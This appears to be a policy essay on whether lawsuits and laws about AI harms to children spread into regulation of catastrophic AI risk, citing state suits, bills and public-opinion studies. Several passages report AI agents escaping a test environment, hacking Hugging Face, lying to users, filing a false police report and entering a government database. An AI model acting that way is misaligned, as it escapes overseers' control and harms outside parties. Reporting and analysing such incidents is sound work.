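State officials who first confronted OpenAI over harm to children have begun asking courts to restrict its most advanced research, but no court appears to have agreed. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required OpenAI to keep a safety committee that can stop a model's release. This is the binding duty with the clearest link to a teenager's death. The main state laws on catastrophic risk, and the commitments AI companies made in late 2026, mostly had other causes.

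### The eight state suits of October 2026

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 relied mainly on consumer-protection law, alleging that the company had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. In public, they talked mostly about children. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused big technology companies of treating children as "lab rats" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Her complaint includes suits by bereaved parents among its examples.

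The states apply the same legal theory to a danger that has little to do with children. They allege that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into other companies and lied to users. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tested its products, and say it could have foreseen the agents' behavior. Idaho told its court that the public faced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI said it was reviewing what it calls misaligned models and had found nothing close to one agent's hack of another AI company, which was discovered in July.

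Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of creating a façade of safety, partly by pledging more of its computing power to safety research and not following through. In July 2023, the company promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. The states are using a consumer claim to challenge a broken promise on frontier safety. If a judge found the pledge deceptive, other AI companies would have a legal reason to keep their voluntary promises on catastrophic risk.

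The states may struggle to show that the pledge misled ordinary customers, since a parent choosing a homework tool had probably never heard of it. A victory could also lead companies to make fewer safety promises, or to word them so vaguely that nobody can tell whether they have been kept, to avoid being sued for breaking them.

Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. According to Novak Jones (2026), in *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, the states as a group want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. They also want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. The ban is the demand closest to Iowa's count, but it is unclear whether the count is meant to support it or a narrower order about the tests.

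Such a ban would go much further than anything a court has required of a chatbot company. People worry about self-improving AI because each version could help build a more capable one faster than anyone could check the new one. No accepted test can show that a model is aligned, so a judge who took the condition literally might halt the research.

Judges usually fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If the states prove only that OpenAI misled parents, a judge could make it correct its claims but would have little basis for restricting its research. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which may support a broader order, as it did against Meta in New Mexico. But the judge there declined to impose some limits on Meta alone, and OpenAI could object even more strongly to a research ban that left its rivals free to continue. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging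 ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, quotes the company asking for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

If the cases settle, as Meta's did, the demands about children are more likely to survive than the one about self-improving models. OpenAI already has a teen version, which it could strengthen at modest cost. Iowa planned to pay its outside lawyers a share of whatever the state recovers, which gives those lawyers more reason to seek money than limits on research. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said when the suits were announced that the states did not mean to impede AI's progress, "but it can't hurt our children." An official who takes that view may not insist on a clause that would slow OpenAI.

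The coalition is also fairly small. Platformer notes that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with the eight who sued OpenAI, and that all of the eight except Arizona's are Republicans. Another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over privacy and product safety, so more may sue.

### How escaped agents entered the states' cases

The record of Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird helps show where the allegations about agents came from. Her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) announced that she had joined the August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general about sexual conversations with children. That December she signed a second letter about chatbots' effects on vulnerable users.

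In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition told OpenAI to stop running tests like the one that led to the hack until it could do so responsibly. In their letter, the states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated, and that an agent had escaped through a software vulnerability (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Ten weeks later, Bird included both harm to children and the testing of agents in one lawsuit.

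Her earlier work on child safety may have made that easier. Her office had been dealing with chatbot companies for a year, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of states was already investigating OpenAI by June. But the hack alone was enough to prompt some states to act. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's failure to control the model had broken the state's consumer-protection law, and he justified it by the danger of "rogue AI", not by a case about a child. Without the hack, Iowa would probably not have brought a count about testing agents.

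Florida's case is especially informative because the state sued before the hack and asked for much more after it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, begins with "Not so" and a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The state used Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists the ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

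In June, Florida sought remedies suited to a consumer case. EPIC reports that the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and a parent's consent, and to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

By late September, Florida had asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces an Ars Technica report. The order would stop OpenAI from developing its product further without "third-party approved safety guardrails" while the case continues. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

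The hack is the most likely reason for the change, although growing public alarm about AI that summer may have contributed. Child safety still played a practical part because Florida already had a case against OpenAI and could ask the same judge for an injunction without starting a new lawsuit. A state that had never sued over chatbots would have needed months to prepare a lawsuit.

### A child-safety group sues to stop new models

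In November 2026 Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that had helped ParentsTogether test Character.AI, went to court over catastrophic risk directly. It joined Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Unlike the states' proposed ban, the order would also cover OpenAI's main American rivals.

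Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July hack, then describes other incidents, including one agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and another's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The groups also use the companies' own warnings against them, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

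California's unfair competition law lets private parties seek a court order against a business practice that breaks another law. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from their planned work, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 when a doctors' association sued an insurer. They are asking for an order instead of damages, which avoids the problem that no company could pay for a catastrophe. But a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole industry.

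One of the groups' lawyers, Matthew Platkin, sued the chat platform Discord over children's safety when he was New Jersey's attorney general, a job he held until January 2026. His involvement and Heat Initiative's show that people and organisations can apply what they learned from child-safety cases to disputes about catastrophic risk. But the groups based their argument on hacking, biological weapons and the loss of human control, and they could have made it without any lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

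### The Delaware and California conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025. A nonprofit controlled the company, and both officials had to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose while OpenAI turned its business into a more conventional corporation. They could have sued to block the change, which OpenAI needed to raise money on ordinary terms.

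On 5 September 2025, ten days after the Raines sued, attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California wrote to OpenAI's board. They cited the suicide of a young Californian who had talked at length to ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and said that whatever safeguards were in place "did not work." They tied these deaths to their review of OpenAI's proposed restructuring, telling the board that safety was part of the company mission that they, as attorneys general, had to protect.

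The two officials let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, with conditions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee had to keep its authority over the company's safety practices, including the power to halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair could not sit on the new corporation's board. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors have to consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits. California's agreement also commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others.

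These conditions are the best evidence that a child's death influenced a duty on catastrophic risk. The officials who wrote about Adam's death went on to protect a committee that can stop the release of any dangerous model. But OpenAI had already set up the committee in May 2024 and said that September that it could delay releases. Jennings had begun asking about the restructuring in October 2024, long before the Raines sued, and by May 2025 public pressure had led OpenAI to agree that the nonprofit would stay in control.

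The deaths therefore came late in a negotiation that was already about who would control a very powerful technology. They probably made it harder for Jennings and Bonta to approve the restructuring without firm safety terms, and may have made OpenAI less willing to fight over those terms. They are less likely to have determined the terms themselves, which follow from longstanding worries that investors would overrule the company's safety staff.

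The committee's power to stop a release doesn't help when a model escapes during internal testing. The models that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI. The committee could have used its general authority to insist on safer tests, but the 2025 conditions did not require it to.

### The December 2025 letter

Attorneys general asked for outside audits of chatbots in December 2025. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards* describes a letter in which a coalition of 42 demanded that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies better protect children and other vulnerable users. They were concerned about what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs.

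TechCrunch reported that they wanted independent auditors, including academics and civil-society groups, to examine models before release and publish the results without needing the company's approval. They also wanted companies to treat psychological harm like a security breach, with set deadlines for responding and notices to the people affected.

Auditors with that much access could also have looked for catastrophic risks, but the officials did not ask them to. The letter had no legal force, though the officials implied that they might sue.

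Within a year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders examine their models from inside the company. The resemblance suggests that the December letter may have influenced them, but the companies chose organisations that mainly study dangerous abilities, loss of control and how models work internally. If the letter had been the main reason, at least some of the assessors would probably specialise in children or mental health.

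### Two bills from the same senators

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They introduced the second bill on 29 September 2025, 13 days after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to Hawley's subcommittee. It would make developers submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy programme that would test for risks such as loss of control and use by hostile states. A company that deployed a model without taking part could be fined at least $1 million a day.

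The bill on advanced AI followed the parents' testimony, but the two senators had wanted something similar for years. In September 2023, before the parents began to sue, the senators published a framework for AI legislation that included licences for advanced models, an independent body to oversee them, and protections for children. They already cared about both subjects, so their support for both bills is weak evidence that concern about child safety led them to act on advanced AI.

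The GUARD Act won unanimous approval in committee, while the testing bill went to a different committee and does not appear to have received a vote. The comparison is imperfect because committees and their chairs differ, but it suggests that senators' enthusiasm for protecting children didn't lead their colleagues to support testing advanced models.

### The thresholds in California and New York

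California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best-known state laws on catastrophic risk, and neither treats a teenager's suicide as a catastrophe. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

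The threshold of more than 50 deaths applies to a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a separate conversation, would not meet it. The deaths would also not fit easily under any of the listed dangers, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is not normally evading anyone's control.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A single death is far below the threshold in either version.

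SB 53 has one provision that can apply to a single death. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. If an escaped agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would have to report it. A suicide after a long conversation with an ordinary chatbot would probably not count, even if the chatbot had broken its developer's rules, unless regulators took a very broad view of "loss of control".

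Both laws also began before the campaign could have influenced them much. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill on advanced AI that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, a few weeks before Garcia sued. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act two months before the Raines sued. By the time the governors signed, teenagers' use of chatbots had become national news, which may have made any AI safety law easier to defend. But neither law depended on that coverage to pass, and California addressed children's safety separately, in SB 243 and later in Adam's Law.

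### Preemption: one vote and one order

Child-safety groups have done more to protect frontier-safety laws than to create them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have threatened rules on both child safety and catastrophic risk, including the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision, and SB 53, which was still a bill.

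Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise in the Senate that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child-safety laws that did not unduly burden AI systems. Child-safety groups objected that this condition would nullify the exemption. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it could let technology companies continue to exploit children and others. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

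Besides the child-safety groups, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the federal moratorium, and Blackburn also wanted to protect musicians in her state from AI imitations. The vote margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting for it once it was sure to fail. Still, concern about children was one of Blackburn's stated reasons, and her reversal ended the compromise. The child-safety groups are therefore part of the reason California could pass SB 53 three months later without violating a federal moratorium.

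In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. The order had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

The order protected state child-safety laws only by limiting what officials could propose to Congress. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with no exemption for those on child safety. Troutman Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, reports that the White House tried at least twice to block state bills that would have protected children from AI, one in Utah and one in Florida. The Utah bill was probably HB 286, which would have required developers of advanced models to publish plans for both public safety and child protection. It doesn't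 appear to have become law. If the White House objected mainly to the public-safety requirement, the child-protection requirement might have passed in a separate bill.

Child-safety groups have continued to oppose broad preemption. Troutman Mitchell describes the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition that launched in March 2026 and plans to spend at least $10 million that year. Members of nine organisations sit on its policy council, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition wants to counter Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, which was then running advertisements in New York and Texas. In New York, the fund opposed Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The coalition and people worried about catastrophic risk therefore share an opponent, even when they want different laws.

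But child-safety groups would have less reason to oppose a federal law that overrode state AI laws but exempted child protections, as the December order proposed, than they had to oppose the moratorium. A frontier AI law would then depend on its own supporters, who are fewer than bereaved parents and less sympathetic to most voters.

### What came before the commitments of late 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny than any child-safety law had required. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of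 embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI then proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made the suggestion on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal binds nobody unless OpenAI's competitors accept it.

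| Date in 2026 | Commitment or proposal | What came shortly before | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access | Disclosures that its models had hacked outside systems during tests; the state suits against OpenAI the day before | Whether its models are safe and under control |
| Mid-November | OpenAI agrees terms with four outside assessors | The July hack; Florida's request for an injunction; the eight state suits; Anthropic's announcement; the nonprofits' suit | Whether its models are safe and under control |
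| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on capability | Its report, eight days earlier, of rapid gains in how well its models predict text | Keeping people in control of AI more capable than themselves |

Security incidents and new capabilities explain these steps much better than child safety does. OpenAI suggested defining the limits by how well a model predicts text, which roughly indicates how capable it is but not how it treats teenagers. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. The assessors' work could incidentally benefit children, for example by revealing that a model often ignores its developer's rules, but that was not its main purpose.

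Child-safety pressure could still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. By the time it announced its assessors, nine states had sued it, largely over harm to children, and Florida had asked for guardrails approved by an outsider. Bringing in outside assessors would help OpenAI answer those complaints. Facing so many lawsuits, OpenAI might also have wanted to improve its reputation before selling shares to the public, which Novak Jones says it was preparing to do.

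Anthropic's timing makes this less convincing. None of the nine states had sued it, and it doesn't offer its chatbot, Claude, to under-18s, so it had faced much less pressure over children than OpenAI had. Yet it announced its arrangement with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement and gave up at least as much control over what the assessors publish. Anthropic's announcement came one day after the states sued OpenAI, so it could hardly have negotiated the arrangement in response. Both companies, however, had models that escaped from tests and hacked into other organisations' systems that summer.

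## Does concern for children spread to catastrophic risk?

Child-safety pressure could still reduce catastrophic risk over a longer period, by changing what voters and campaigners ask for. A parent who stops trusting OpenAI because of Adam Raine's death might go on to support safety tests for its most advanced models, or might be satisfied once ChatGPT has an age limit. Researchers have tested a related question, whether fear of catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms, and mostly found that it doesn't.

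### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

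The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
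|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
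| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, and they didn't consistently make present harms seem less serious. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Judging from that study's unadjusted p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

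But a person can be highly concerned about every danger at once, while a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that cites the experiments, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That seems a reasonable default for individuals but a much less safe one for legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

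### The test that transfer needs

Whether concern spreads depends on whether reading about harm to children makes people more or less worried about catastrophe. This can't be inferred from the result in the other direction. A story about a chatbot and a lonely teenager might make readers distrust AI companies in general, and so take warnings about more powerful systems seriously. It might also make them see AI as another unsafe consumer product, with an age limit as the obvious remedy.

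Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing this, because one of their groups read headlines only about immediate harms. Their article doesn't report the size of those headlines' effect on fears of catastrophe, but they have published their data, so other researchers could calculate it. Even then, headlines about bias and misinformation may affect people differently from a mother's account of her son's death.

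A direct test would randomly assign people to read about a teenager harmed after using a chatbot, an equally upsetting story unrelated to AI, or nothing at all. Researchers would then ask participants how much they worried about catastrophe and have them divide a fixed budget between age checks, crisis services and safety tests for the most capable models. If readers of the chatbot story gave more to the safety tests than the other groups did, their concern would have spread. If they gave less to the tests and more to age checks, concern for children would have displaced concern about catastrophe. Asking again a month later would show whether either effect lasted.

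Google searches provide slight evidence from outside the laboratory. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths, including those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. In August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" also rose from almost nothing, and searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak, which the paper attributes to the same news.

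If that is right, a child's death led some people to look up extinction. But the paper dates the small peak to mid-August, and the Raines didn't sue until August 26, so other AI news may have caused it. We also can't tell from search totals whether the same people looked up both subjects. The rise in searches for regulation is better evidence that the deaths made people want rules, but it isn't evidence that they wanted rules for the most capable models.

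### Why extinction is a weak campaign message

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with harms that people can easily imagine. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to build public concern about AI. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of accelerating AI progress feel unrealistic. By contrast, almost any parent can imagine losing a child. A vivid case also makes such deaths seem more common than they may be, which helps a campaign without helping the public judge the risk.

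The psychology comes from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. It does include a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, carried out on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

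Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their wording mattered less. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children may therefore be the better subject for a political campaign, despite the lower score.

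Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The method measures only relative appeal, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. An engineered virus is also a catastrophic risk, so campaigners who find that extinction puts people off could talk about bioweapons without having to bring up children first.

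A British trial seems to have reached a similar result on extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, outlined the trial in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund. It planned to show different groups messages about different harms and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. According to a forum post about the results, the trial had 3,467 participants and scored harms out of 100 for their power to mobilise them. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial apparently had no message specifically about children, so the relationships score may understate how well a campaign about teenagers and companion chatbots would do.

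People might still be persuaded about extinction directly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusually open to its argument. But a talk followed by a discussion gives people time to follow an argument, which a one-line petition message doesn't.

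People can evidently worry about large, impersonal dangers, even if campaigning on them is harder, so the claim that a danger must feel personal also needs qualifying. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study in which 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

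### Has fear of losing control of AI fallen?

According to the same forum post, public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years in the Seismic Foundation's surveys. If so, concern about catastrophe fell just as chatbots' effects on children became national news, which would be some evidence against the idea that concern for children spreads to catastrophic risk.

The claim that concern fell over two years doesn't hold up well. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The foundation's announcement mentions no such fall, and its only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. A two-year trend would also need an earlier survey for comparison, and a change in the question or the countries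 alone could produce a large difference. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the foundation's report, say that concern about losing control has held steady at around 60%.

Later surveys don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the fear has disappeared. In a follow-up with Seismic, the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) found Swedes more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed in 2025. Sweden was not in the first survey, so this is a difference between countries, not a change over time. In June, a month before the Hugging Face hack, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a global poll in which loss of human control was among the most common fears.

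Worries about AI don't always rise together. In YouGov's American polls, the share of people with little or no trust in AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50% between two rounds, but the share of workers worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI has stayed at 34% or 35% since July 2023. Gallup did find two concerns rising together in 2026, when trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27% and concern about job losses rose. These polls didn't ask about catastrophe, but their results are a reason not to assume that growing alarm about one harm will increase alarm about another.

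### What the campaigners ask for

Campaigning organisations choose which public worries to turn into demands, and most child-safety groups have asked mainly for protections for minors. Megan Garcia asked Congress, among other things, to preserve state liability law, which would also help the victims of a larger disaster, but she did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities.

The Alliance for a Better Future has given this side of the debate substantial funding, though the minimum it plans to spend is only about a tenth of what its opponent, the industry-backed fund Leading the Future, announced in 2025. The groups in the coalition share an opponent with supporters of frontier-safety laws, but that doesn't mean they are demanding such laws. They can agree that chatbots shouldn't have sexual conversations with children without having a view on bioweapons.

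Encode, the youth organisation, works against child sexual abuse material and also co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. But it had co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, before Garcia sued, so the parents' campaign can't explain its interest in frontier safety. Its record is better evidence that one organisation can work on both subjects than that concern for children leads to concern about catastrophe.

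Heat Initiative is a more promising example because it began with child safety and later joined the suit to stop five companies from developing new models. But even that suit is based on the July hack and similar incidents, not on harm to children.

### A first message or a substitute

Optimists think that starting with a concrete message about children will lead people to care about larger risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmentalism, in which separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They think pressure over chatbots and suicide could produce tests and audits that governments later extend to catastrophic risks. They agree with Leicht that a movement devoted only to AI's catastrophic risks would probably fail, but they think a broader one could succeed.

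They also describe how their plan could go wrong. Lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating any wider oversight, and the industry might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Both have already partly happened. Most of the companies' changes have been age limits or parental controls, and ITIF has argued that the campaign is a moral panic.

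Protecting children could instead draw attention away from catastrophic risk. The experiments give little support for this among ordinary people, who seem able to worry about several things at once. It is more plausible among politicians, who advanced the GUARD Act but not the same senators' bill to test advanced models. However, the testing bill might have stalled even without the work on chatbots and children.

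Stories about children get people interested in regulating AI, and there is little reason to think they make people less afraid of catastrophe. But the data don't show that these stories make anyone more willing to restrict the most capable models. Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect that to happen by itself, and they advise campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs better governance.
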